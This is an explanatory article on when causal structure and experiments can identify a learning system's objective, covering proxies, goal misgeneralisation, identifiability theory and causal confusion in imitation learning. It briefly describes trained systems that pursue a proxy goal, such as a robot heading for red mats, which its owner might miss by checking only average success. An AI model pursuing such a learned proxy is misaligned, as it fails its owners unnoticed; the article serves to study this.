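# When causal structure and experiments can identify a learner's objective

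## What does it mean to identify a learner's objective?

Designers seldom write a goal into a machine learning system. The system acquires whatever goal it ends up pursuing through training on examples, rewards or human judgements. Training data often fit more than one goal. If what the designers want always occurs together with something else, a system that pursues the other thing will do just as well in training. Identifying a learner's objective means establishing, from data and stated assumptions, which candidate goal the system actually has. Researchers who work on this problem borrow much of their method from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what can be learned from data about the effects of actions.

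A hypothetical delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for leaving a parcel at the front door and 0 for leaving it anywhere else. At every house on the training route, a red mat lies in front of the door. After 10,000 episodes, most of them successful and some ending with a parcel on the lawn, two rules fit the records: "the reward is for the door" and "the reward is for the mat". Both predict every reward correctly, and another million episodes on the same route would not show which is right. For one further episode, the mat is moved to the garden gate and the robot leaves its parcel at the bare door. It still earns the reward, which rules out the mat rule. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, in which a maze agent earns its reward at doors that all happen to be red and may later head for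 blue doors or for red things that are not doors.

The owner's wish for parcels at the door is the *intended objective*, and the 10,000 records are the evidence for it. The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes the finished robot's behaviour, including at houses unlike those on the training route. The mat is a *proxy*, a quantity that correlates with the intended objective in training but may stop doing so later. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses "proxy" more broadly, for everything that stands in for the true objective during learning, namely the loss function (the formula that scores errors) and the distribution of the data. The broader usage is useful here because the robot's reward formula is exactly right and the problem comes entirely from where the mats were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) would classify the robot's failure as *goal misgeneralisation*,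 in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data, rather than *goal misspecification*, in which developers supply an imperfect version of the goal they intend.

### Two inference problems

Identifying a learner's objective can mean identifying the objective its owner intended or the one it learned. The learner has to infer the intended objective from training data, while an observer has to infer the learned objective from the trained system's behaviour. Moving the mat helps with both problems, but the learner needs to see the reward that follows, whereas the observer only needs to see where the robot walks. Solving one problem does not solve the other. Even if the records are enough to identify the door as the intended goal, training may still produce a robot that heads for mats. An auditor may also establish that the robot heads for mats without learning what its owner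 wanted.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the learner's problem. Let S be the set of situations available for training (strictly, a set of probability distributions over the environment), and let a policy be a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every situation in S. The paper's example is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are both optimal in training. The two goals require different labels when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the robot's, because the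 engineer cannot correctly label the examples that would separate the two goals.

Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ, and that in some situation outside S every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U. If the training method may return any agent that is optimal throughout S, then it may return one that pursues Ũ elsewhere. The result follows quickly from the definitions, but it depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't favor some agents over others that score equally well. Actual learning algorithms are more likely to return some of these agents than others, so the lemma shows that training isn't guaranteed to produce an agent that pursues U outside S, but not how often it fails to.

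To study the observer's problem, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system acts as if guided by an internal model of the world, and ask what an outsider can conclude from its decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility. Several internal models can fit the same record but lead to different actions once the environment changes. The ambiguity is greater if the goal is also unknown, because the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model with a goal, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*. If the robot follows the mat to the gate, it may be pursuing mats, or it may be pursuing doors and treating a red mat as the mark of a door. The observer can therefore conclude less from the moved mat than the learner can, because the learner reads the reward directly.

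We can say that a robot pursues an objective without meaning that it stores one. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *mesa-objective* only for an objective that a system represents internally and uses to search among its options. A *behavioural objective* is one that the system's behaviour appears to optimise, and arguably everything has one. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. That description fits every observation but is useless because it predicts nothing beyond those observations. Levine's thermostat is a more instructive example. "It keeps the room warm" describes the device well until someone wires its output to an air conditioner, after which it chills the room.

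A learned objective is worth naming to the extent that it keeps predicting behaviour when circumstances change. Brown and Young (2026) take a similar approach in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, defining a maze agent's preferences by which of two objects it reaches first over 100 episodes, without making claims about its inner workings. A single score per object predicted the favoured object in about 90% of held-out pairs. Bellot and colleagues are similarly cautious about beliefs. Their causal models represent a system's decision-making in a way that tracks its behaviour, whatever its actual architecture.

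### Causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable, each stating how that variable's value arises from its direct causes and from noise. For the robot, let X be the position of the door, M the position of the mat, A the place where the robot leaves the parcel, and R the reward:

- X := noise (houses differ)
- M := X
- A := f(X, M, noise)
- R := 1 if A = X, and 0 otherwise

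Unlike an ordinary equals sign, ":=" has a direction. The door's position determines where the mat goes, but moving the mat to the gate does not move the door.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(M = gate) replaces the equation M := X with M := gate and leaves the other equations unchanged. Treating the others as unchanged is a substantive assumption, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy. They warn that it can fail, for example, when giving a patient a treatment also changes how the outcome is measured. Similarly, if a camera scores the robot's deliveries and uses the mat to find the door, moving the mat also breaks the scoring, and the experiment's results are misleading.

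*Observational data* are recorded without intervening on the variables in question. Such data can show an association between two variables even when neither affects the other. *Confounding* is an association produced by a common cause. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Bookshelves don't protect gums, but higher socioeconomic position leads to both more books and more dental care.

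Confounding is sometimes curable without an experiment. Wang and colleagues use a job-training programme T, later employment Y, and background characteristics L, such as education and motivation, which affect both enrolment and employment. If L includes every common cause, then

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σₗ P(Y | T = t, L = l) · P(L = l).

The formula compares participants with non-participants within each group l, then averages over the whole population. A comparison that ignored the groups would instead weight them by who happened to enrol. The formula needs both participants and non-participants in every group. If a group lacks either, there is no data for the corresponding term, a problem called *missing coverage* or lack of overlap.

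The robot has this problem. Door position is a common cause of where the mat lies and where a parcel earns a reward. The records include door position, so the confounding could be removed by comparing episodes with the same door position but different mat positions, except that the records contain no such episodes.

*Selection* also produces associations between two variables when whether a case enters the data depends on both. The glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cites studies restricted to hospital patients, in which risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can appear negatively related. Among admitted patients, knowing whether one cause of admission is present helps predict whether the other is. In the robot's case, suppose householders scatter their mats at random, but the delivery firm archives only recordings that show parcel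 and mat in the same frame. Parcels in the archive then lie beside mats, although the mats had no effect on where the parcels were left. According to the glossary, failing to adjust for a common cause can create bias, whereas adjusting for a common effect, or sampling on it, can create bias that was not there before.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. *Association*, written P(y | x), concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, if we see a parcel on the mat, how likely is a reward? *Intervention*, P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if we act. If we move the mat to the gate, will a parcel at the door earn a reward? *Counterfactuals*, P(yₓ | x′, y′), concern what would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred. If yesterday's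 parcel earned a reward at the door, would it still have earned one there had the mat been at the gate?

The last two questions have the same answer when the reward has no noise, but in general their answers differ. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss. Before the toss, guessing heads is worth as much as guessing tails, so the effect of the choice is zero. If you guess heads and lose, tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000. Computing this effect means keeping the noise as it was (the coin fell tails), changing the guess and working out the consequence. No experiment can rerun that particular toss, which is why counterfactual answers usually need stronger assumptions than interventional ones.

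More data from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at the next. Pearl states that passive observation cannot yield interventional quantities, however large the dataset. Assumptions can make the inference possible, as they did for job training. Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that without such assumptions, substantive causal inference is possible only in a topologically negligible set of models.

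### A definition of identifiability

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, offer a definition wide enough to cover rewards as well as causal effects. Start with a set of candidate models. Let λ(s) be the data that model s would generate, and θ(s) the value that the sought quantity takes in s. Given observed data ℓ, the quantity is *identifiable* if there is a single value ϑ such that

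θ(s) = ϑ for every candidate s with λ(s) = ℓ.

A quantity is identified when every model consistent with the data gives it the same value. When these models give different values, the set of those values is the *identification region*. Data that shrink this region without reducing it to a single value achieve *partial identification*.

"Data" here usually means the whole distribution that unlimited sampling would reveal. Basse and Bojinov credit the economist Tjalling Koopmans with distinguishing, in 1949, between the uncertainty that comes from finite samples and the limits that remain with infinitely many observations. The robot's difficulty is of the second kind. The model above and a rival with R := 1 if A = M generate identical records as long as M = X. Under do(M = gate), however, a parcel at the door earns 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The identification region is therefore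 {0, 1}, which rules out neither possible reward.

*Estimating Causal Effects in Gaussian Linear SCMs with Finite Data* (Maiti and Jain, 2025) gives the standard definition of identifiability for causal effects. An effect P(y | do(z)) is identifiable from a causal diagram if any two models with that diagram and the same distribution of observed variables give the effect the same value. The definition also requires every combination of observed values to have positive probability, a condition the robot's records violate.

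Whether an objective can be identified always depends on the set of candidates considered, and it is easy to make that set too small. Two more reward rules fit the robot's training records perfectly. Under one, a parcel must be both at the door and on the mat, while under the other, either is enough.

| Reward rule | Mat at door, parcel there | Mat at door, parcel on lawn | Mat at gate, parcel at door | Mat at gate, parcel on mat |
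|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Door and mat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Door or mat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the mat is at the door, all four rules assign the same rewards. One rewarded delivery to the door without the mat eliminates "mat" and "door and mat". This decides between the original two candidates, "door" and "mat", but leaves "door or mat" possible. Eliminating that rule takes a second delivery, to the mat at the gate, that receives no reward. An assumption could also eliminate all three rules. An engineer who knows that the reward doesn't depend on mats can rule them out without moving anything, though nothing in the training records could confirm that knowledge.

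Even a fully identified objective may not be the one a system learns. Suppose the mat lies away from the door in 500 of the 10,000 episodes, and in each of those 500 the robot leaves its parcel either at the door or on the mat. The door rule still predicts every reward, while the mat rule gets all 500 wrong, so the data now distinguish the two. But the mat rule is right in the other 9,500 episodes, and a robot that always went to the mat would earn its reward 95% of the time. Whether training then replaces the mat rule with the door rule depends on how long it runs, how heavily it penalises the remaining errors and which features the robot learns most readily. Brown and Young found that shape tended to affect their agents' choices among unfamiliar objects more than colour did, though each training goal had both a fixed colour and a fixed shape. A robot whose camera registered red patches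 sooner than door frames could favour colour instead, and an owner who checked only its average success might notice little wrong.

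## Why can observational data fail to separate a cause from a correlate?

The delivery robot's records could not separate the door rule from the mat rule because the mat always lay at the door. Data can also fail even when every combination of values occurs, as two models built from coins show.

In the *direct model*, X is a fair coin and Y equals X with probability 0.8. In the *hidden-cause model*, a fair coin U that nobody records sets X := U, and Y equals U with probability 0.8. X has no effect on Y in the hidden-cause model. Both models nevertheless generate the same joint distribution:

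| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under either model, someone who sees X = 1 should expect Y = 1 with probability 0.8. The models differ when someone sets X to 1. In the direct model, Y still follows X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8. In the hidden-cause model, the intervention replaces X := U but does not change U, so Y still follows a fair coin and the probability is 0.5. A third model, in which Y is the coin and X copies it, would produce the same table and also give 0.5.

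No analysis of observational data alone can separate a cause from a correlate. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives the standard argument that a formula using only the observational distribution would have to return two different numbers for the same input.

The table does narrow the answer. Half of all cases already have X = 1, and setting X to 1 changes nothing in them, so at least 0.4 of all cases would end with Y = 1. In the other half X was 0, and anywhere from none to all of them would have had Y = 1 if X had been set to 1. The interventional probability therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.9. This is partial identification, and it requires no causal assumption beyond the meaning of an intervention.

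### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard showed in 2020 that the coin example is typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* concerns Pearl's three levels of question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one in a structural causal model if every model that matches that model at the lower level also matches it at the higher. They proved that the models in which this happens form a set of measure zero.

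Measure generalises length and volume. A single point on a line has length zero, so a number drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.5, even though 0.5 is in the interval. Similarly, "almost always" in the theorem means that exceptions may exist, but a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over possible models has probability zero of being one.

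The "almost" is unnecessary for the step from observation to intervention. Ibeling and Icard show that an observational distribution never fixes all the interventional ones unless assumptions rule out some of the models. The rare exceptions occur in the step from interventions to counterfactuals, and fully deterministic systems are the simplest case. But even deterministic models can fit the same history and predict different results once somebody intervenes, as the robot's door and mat rules do. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) compares such models.

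Observational data can lack much of the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the model's size.

The theorem covers all structural causal models, but researchers rarely need to consider all of them. Ibeling and Icard note that if researchers can assume linear effects, non-Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes, observational data are enough to learn any of the remaining models. Researchers must then defend those assumptions.

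### Searching for the causal graph

*Causal discovery* is the search for a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Many methods look for *conditional independences*. X and Y are independent given Z if someone who already knows Z could not predict Y any better by also learning X.

Suppose X and Y are each linked to Z but not to each other. The arrows could form a chain in either direction (X → Z → Y or X ← Z ← Y) or a fork (X ← Z → Y). In all three graphs, X and Y are associated, but independent given Z. If both arrows point into Z (X → Z ← Y, called a *collider*), X and Y are independent until someone selects or compares cases by their value of Z. Independence tests can therefore identify the collider, but cannot distinguish among the two chains and the fork.

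Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*. When there are no hidden variables, two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. X → Y and Y → X are therefore equivalent, so a search based on independences cannot determine the direction of the arrow between two coins, though an intervention could.

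A typical search begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link whenever some set of other variables makes the pair independent, then orients the colliders. Removing links depends on *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Without it, an independence might arise because effects happen to cancel, and would not be evidence that a link is absent. For example, cold weather cools a house, but if a perfect thermostat offsets every change, indoor temperature has no association with the weather outside.

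The robot's training records also violate faithfulness. The door and the mat are always in the same position in these records, so once we know where one is, the other's position adds no information about the reward. A search that removed links on this evidence would remove both, leaving neither the door nor the mat as a direct cause of the reward.

Ibeling and Icard cite a result that violations of faithfulness have measure zero for any fixed graph. This is little reassurance when someone has arranged the exact relationship, as the thermostat's manufacturer has. Demonstrations by an expert who always reacts in the same way can violate faithfulness for a similar reason.

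### Why a larger network does not help

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that even a large neural network will not necessarily recover the true mechanisms from observational data, although neural networks can approximate almost any function. They define *neural causal models*, structural causal models whose equations are neural networks, and show that for any structural causal model with finitely many discrete values, there is a neural one that matches it at all three levels.

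Neural models are still subject to this limit because they can reproduce every structural causal model. Suppose the true model's observational distribution does not determine the effect of some intervention. Then, by definition, a rival model fits the same observations but predicts a different effect, and some neural model reproduces that rival. A network trained to fit the observations may learn the rival, and improving the fit would not reveal the error. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the limit to models that merge detailed variables into coarser ones.

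Xia and colleagues describe a simulated study of diet and blood pressure in which a hidden factor affects both. They construct four networks that reproduce the observed data exactly. The probability of high blood pressure if everyone ate plenty of vegetables is 0.375 in a network without a hidden common cause and 0.516 in one where blood pressure influences diet. Two more networks, with hidden causes chosen to make this probability as low and as high as the data permit, give 0.211 and 0.648. Depending on the network, a researcher could conclude that vegetables help, do nothing or do harm. None of the four gives the simulation's true value, 0.469.

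Causal knowledge can rescue the study without an experiment. Suppose a third variable, sodium intake S, is on record, and a doctor can vouch that diet D affects blood pressure B only through sodium and that the hidden factor does not affect sodium directly. The effect then follows from observed quantities:

P(B = 1 | do(D = 1)) = Σₛ P(S = s | D = 1) · Σ_d P(B = 1 | D = d, S = s) · P(D = d).

The inner sum gives the effect of setting sodium to s, averaging over diet to remove the hidden factor's influence. It is 0.375 for low sodium and 0.75 for high sodium. Among people who eat plenty of vegetables, 75% have low sodium and 25% have high sodium, so the answer is 0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.469. Every network that fits the data and is consistent with the doctor's diagram must give this number, even if other details differ.

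Xia and colleagues use that observation to test whether an effect is identifiable. They train one network to make the effect as large as possible and another to make it as small as possible, with both constrained by the causal diagram and the data. If the two networks agree, the effect is identifiable. On simulated data from eight diagrams, the gap between their estimates shrank towards zero in the four identifiable cases and stayed wide in the other four. The test assumes the diagram is correct, so with a wrong diagram the networks could agree on a wrong answer.

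Thomas concludes from the same limits that a shortage of theory, rather than of data or scale, holds back general artificial intelligence. The theorems do not support so broad a conclusion, because they apply to a learner that has only passive observations and no causal assumptions, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts on its environment and can observe the results.

### Three sources of ambiguity

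Missing coverage, confounding or selection, and unseen inputs can all leave an intended objective open, but they have different cures.

The robot's original problem is *missing coverage*. If the door, the mat and the parcel can each be in one of four places, there are 64 combinations. Training covers only the 16 in which the mat and door are in the same place. If each reward is 0 or 1, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to assign rewards to the other 48 combinations, so about 281 trillion reward functions fit the records perfectly. The earlier comparison had only four rules because it assumed that the reward depends only on whether the parcel is at the door and whether it is on the mat, and the records had already settled the cases where both or neither are true.

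Only deliveries to houses with mats elsewhere would fill in the missing entries, whether an experimenter moved the mats or the residents left them there. If one house in a thousand on the training route had a stray mat, a large enough sample from that route would supply the missing entries.

If the reward is known to be a fixed function of the three positions, and the records include all three positions and all 64 combinations, the learner can read the reward for each combination directly from the records. It needs no causal assumptions, and it doesn't need to know why mats tend to lie near doors. Much of what looks like a causal problem in reward learning is therefore a lack of data on some combinations. Random errors in the rewards can be averaged out with enough records, as long as their mean is zero within each combination.

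*Confounding* can persist even with full coverage, as it does in this example if a householder's approval replaces the fixed reward. Half the householders are generous and approve 90% of deliveries, while the others approve 50%. Neither group cares about mats, but 80% of the generous householders own one, compared with 20% of the others. Approval is then 82% in houses with mats and 58% in houses without, so a learner could easily infer that people want their parcels near mats.

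More data of the same kind would only estimate this spurious 24-point gap more precisely. Wider coverage would not help either, since both types of householder already appear with and without mats. Assigning mats by lottery would remove the gap, leaving approval at 70% in both groups. Recording which householders are generous and comparing only householders of the same type would also remove it, but this method requires overlap, meaning that each type must appear both with and without mats. In the hidden-cause coin model, recording U would not be enough. It would remove the confounding, but X and U always agree, so the data would still lack cases that show what happens when they differ.

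*Selection* needs a remedy other than randomization, since the mats' positions in the delivery firm example were already random. The firm has to keep all its recordings, or at least know enough about how it chose which to leave out to correct for the omission.

*Unseen inputs* are facts that affect the right answer but are missing from what the learner observes. Suppose 30% of householders leave a note asking for delivery to the side gate, and the robot cannot read notes. Leaving a parcel at the door then earns the reward 70% of the time. A larger sample would estimate that rate more precisely, and randomising the drop-off point would confirm it, but neither would show which householders want the side gate. The robot needs the notes or a reliable indicator of them. If the people who chose the recorded drop-off points had read the notes, the data would also be confounded.

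Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, simulate a similar situation in which a coin flip assigns a treatment, so there is no confounding, but a hidden variable changes how strongly each individual responds. In every setting they tried, their system could estimate the average effect for people with the same visible characteristics. To estimate individual effects, it needed pairs showing the same individual, with the same hidden value, both treated and untreated. Extra experimental pairs matched only on visible characteristics did not help.

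An observer studying the finished robot meets the same three problems, with the robot's action in place of the reward. The observer can often fix missing coverage by setting up the missing cases, but hidden internal steps are harder to deal with. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two systems, one that computes x(y + z) and one that computes xy + xz. They give the same output for every setting of x, y and z, so no experiment that only sets those variables can tell them apart. With x = 2 and y = z = 1, changing x to 3 on only one of its connections gives 6 in the first system and 5 in the second. This difference matters to an engineer who plans to alter one connection, though not to an observer who only wants to predict outputs.

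### Identifiability within a tolerance

The definitions so far assume unlimited data and demand an exact answer. Bynum and colleagues propose a looser standard, *computational identifiability*. It requires a prior π (a probability distribution over possible causal models), a class of estimators, an error tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ. A quantity θ is identifiable in this sense if some estimator φ in the class satisfies

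P(|θ − φ(data)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability covers both the model drawn from π and the data it generates. In practice they simulate many models, train a network to predict the true effect from each dataset, and measure its errors on new ones.

In the coin example, identifiability depends heavily on the prior. If the direct and hidden-cause models are equally likely, an estimate of 0.65 is always within 0.15 of the truth, so the effect is identifiable at that tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, no estimate is close enough to both 0.8 and 0.5, and the best estimator fails half the time. But if the direct model has a prior probability of 95%, always answering 0.8 fails at most 5% of the time at any tolerance, even though the data are no more informative. Someone who wrongly favoured the direct model would therefore conclude that the effect is identifiable and get its value wrong.

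The approach is more useful for planning which data to collect. In one simulation with a hidden common cause, adding experimental data to observational data improved the estimates sharply, especially when confounding was strong, but experimental data alone did worse than observational data alone. The question was what would happen if everyone's natural treatment level rose by one unit. The experiments set the treatment within a fixed range, so they did not show those natural levels.

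A search that finds no adequate estimator is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent from the data or the network may have failed to extract it. On the same task of estimating individual effects, one network architecture explained 89% of the variation and another only 47%. In a related test, a larger dataset made the estimates substantially worse.

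## Why do imitators mistake effects of an action for its causes?

Unlike the delivery robot, which could read its rewards, a system in *imitation learning* has only recordings of an expert at work and has to infer from them what the expert was responding to. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action at each moment from what the expert saw. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argued in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that cloning can fail when the recordings also show effects of the expert's own actions.

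De Haan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, while model B receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's braking well, but only B can drive. A lamp on the dashboard lights up as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the lamp is lit. The paper calls this *causal misidentification*, but *causal confusion*, from its title, became the common name.

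The lamp predicts the expert's actions well because it shows the previous action, which the expert usually repeats. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the expert stops ten times, braking for 30 frames each time. The expert's action changes only 20 times, so the rule "repeat the last action shown by the lamp" matches the expert in 980 frames, or 98% of them. A car that follows this rule on the road, starting with the lamp off, never brakes.

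### A common cause in the past

Let P be whether a pedestrian is ahead, L whether the lamp is lit and A whether the expert brakes, with t counting frames. A simplified causal model is:

- Pₜ := h(Pₜ₋₁, noise) (pedestrians take time to cross)
- Lₜ := Aₜ₋₁
- Aₜ := Pₜ

The lamp has no effect on the expert. It correlates with braking because the expert braked for a pedestrian a moment ago, which lit the lamp, and that pedestrian is usually still in the road. More generally, Xₜ is everything the learner observes at time t, and Zₜ = (Xₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁) is the previous observation and action. Zₜ influences every variable in Xₜ, and an unknown subset of those variables influences the expert's action Aₜ. The rest are *nuisance variables*, which can still correlate with the action through Zₜ.

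Once the clone is driving, its own actions light the lamp, which changes the lamp's relation to the right action but not the pedestrian's. De Haan and colleagues therefore model the change as an intervention on X. The learner's target is P(A | do(X)), the expert's response when somebody else chooses what the expert sees. For example, the expert would keep driving if an experimenter switched on the lamp on an empty road.

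### What Proposition 1 proves

Their Proposition 1 concerns a learner that has already reached this target. Let G* be the expert's true graph and Ĝ the learner's, both with the structure just described. If the learner's model is faithful and gives the same P(A | do(X)) as the expert for every X and A, then Ĝ = G*.

In the proof, setting X from outside removes all the arrows from the past into X, so only a direct arrow can still connect a variable Xᵢ to the action A. Under faithfulness, every arrow makes a difference, so Xᵢ is independent of A exactly when there is no arrow from Xᵢ to A. If two models have the same interventional responses, the same variables affect A in both, so they have the same arrows. Without faithfulness, the learner's graph could include an arrow of strength zero from the lamp to the brake, and the learner would respond perfectly despite having the wrong graph.

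This result shows that a learner which matches the expert under every intervention must have the right graph. It leaves open whether recordings can supply the expert's responses to those interventions. A learner with the right graph may still drive badly, because it must also get the strength of each influence right.

A separate argument, about determinism, counts against relying on recordings. In this family of graphs, faithfulness implies that Xᵢ is a cause of the action if and only if it still carries information about the action once Zₜ is known. A standard search for the graph would test for this. But if the environment is deterministic, Zₜ fixes Xᵢ, so Xᵢ adds no information and the search would delete its arrow to the action even when Xᵢ is a cause, just as it would have dropped the delivery robot's door.

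De Haan and colleagues tried the test on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They gave the learner the previous action as an extra input and measured mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another.

| Input | Information about the action | Information once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
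| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Before conditioning on the past, the nuisance variable (the previous action) looks more important than one of the two real causes. After conditioning, all three look irrelevant. The previous action is part of the past, so its true value in the last column is zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. Both real causes score below 0.027.

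Fixed goals raise the same difficulty, as de Haan and colleagues mention in a footnote. If an expert heads for one destination throughout a run, the destination influences every action, but the previous frame always reveals it. A search of this kind would find that the goal has no effect on the expert's actions.

### More information, worse performance

To measure the harm from such inputs, the team trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations in five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. The other received random noise instead of the number, or the image without the symbol.

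All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Networks that did not see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that did see it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action made better predictions than the one that didn't, but played worse.

The researchers deliberately added the nuisance variable in those tests. For a case that arose naturally, they cite 2019 driving results by Dequan Wang and colleagues from a near-photorealistic video game. Only one of the two networks received the car's recent path as input.

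| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. It shows the symptom, a better predictor that drives worse, but does not establish that copying past actions was the reason. Examining the trained policy is a more direct check. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found that past actions predicted the next action better for clones trained on several past frames than for the experts they imitated. Removing past actions from the inputs may not help, because imitators commonly reconstruct them from a sequence of observations, according to *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*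 (2021).

### Finding the causes by intervention

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. Each of the n input variables may or may not be a cause, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. The first stage trains a single network to act according to any of them. For each training example, the program draws a graph at random, blanks out the inputs that the graph marks as irrelevant, and gives the network a record of which inputs were blanked. This produces one policy per graph, including one that uses the lamp and one that doesn't.

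The second stage chooses among these policies by intervention. In *expert query mode*, the learner collects situations by running a mixture of the policies, picks those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do in them. It then selects the graph whose policy best matches the answers. In *policy execution mode*, the learner needs no expert. It draws a graph, runs that graph's policy for a whole episode, records the total reward, and shifts its later draws towards graphs whose variables have been associated with high rewards. To avoid scoring all 2ⁿ graphs separately, it gives each variable one weight and scores a graph by adding up the weights of its variables.

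On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the true causes. Querying the expert also worked, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, the usual interactive method. In DAgger, the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. It needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards.

The Atari games were harder because images don't arrive as a list of separate factors. The team first trained a second network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally one for each independent feature of the scene. With trial runs, the imitator then did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a clone that used the same compressed images without the planted symbol. Expert queries did not help on any of the three games. The researchers suspect this is because agreement with the expert predicts the score poorly.

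The method also depends on how well the inputs separate causes from nuisances. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation lowered the reward from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries, and from −137 to −145 after 30 trial runs. After mixing, a single input can be part velocity and part previous action, so blanking it out removes some of both.

Trial runs are also limited as a way to identify an objective, because they select the inputs that earn the most reward, which may not be the inputs the expert was using. And they require a reward signal, but people often turn to imitation because they can't write one down.

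### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem is *covariate shift* made worse by feedback, not a confusion about causes. Covariate shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets later. An imitator that brakes by mistake receives its own braking as input, brakes again, and ends up in situations missing from the expert's data.

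They argue mainly that the supposed confounder Zₜ is recorded. If the learner observes everything the expert uses, then P(A | do(X)) = P(A | X), and cloning recovers the expert's policy if the data are unlimited and cover every situation and the network can represent the policy. They therefore attribute the failures in the experiments to too little data or an inadequate model.

This is correct for the brake lamp and compatible with the result about determinism. Lamp and braking share a past cause, but the association between them disappears among frames with the same view of the road. The recording of 1,000 frames includes ten in which a pedestrian has just appeared and the lamp is still off, and ten in which the road has just cleared and the lamp is still on. In all 20, the expert responds to the road rather than the lamp. A test that holds the past fixed fails under determinism, but a comparison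 that holds the rest of the present fixed still works, as long as the recording includes frames like these. They are so rare, however, that a network can get 98% of the recording right without learning anything from them.

Spencer and colleagues base their remedy on these rare cases. If a clone errs on a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its errors over T steps can add up to as much as T²ε, because one slip can lead to errors at every later step. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that bound allows a mistake at every step. An expert who keeps correcting the learner can reduce the total to about Tε, or one mistake in this example, provided that a single slip is easy to recover from.

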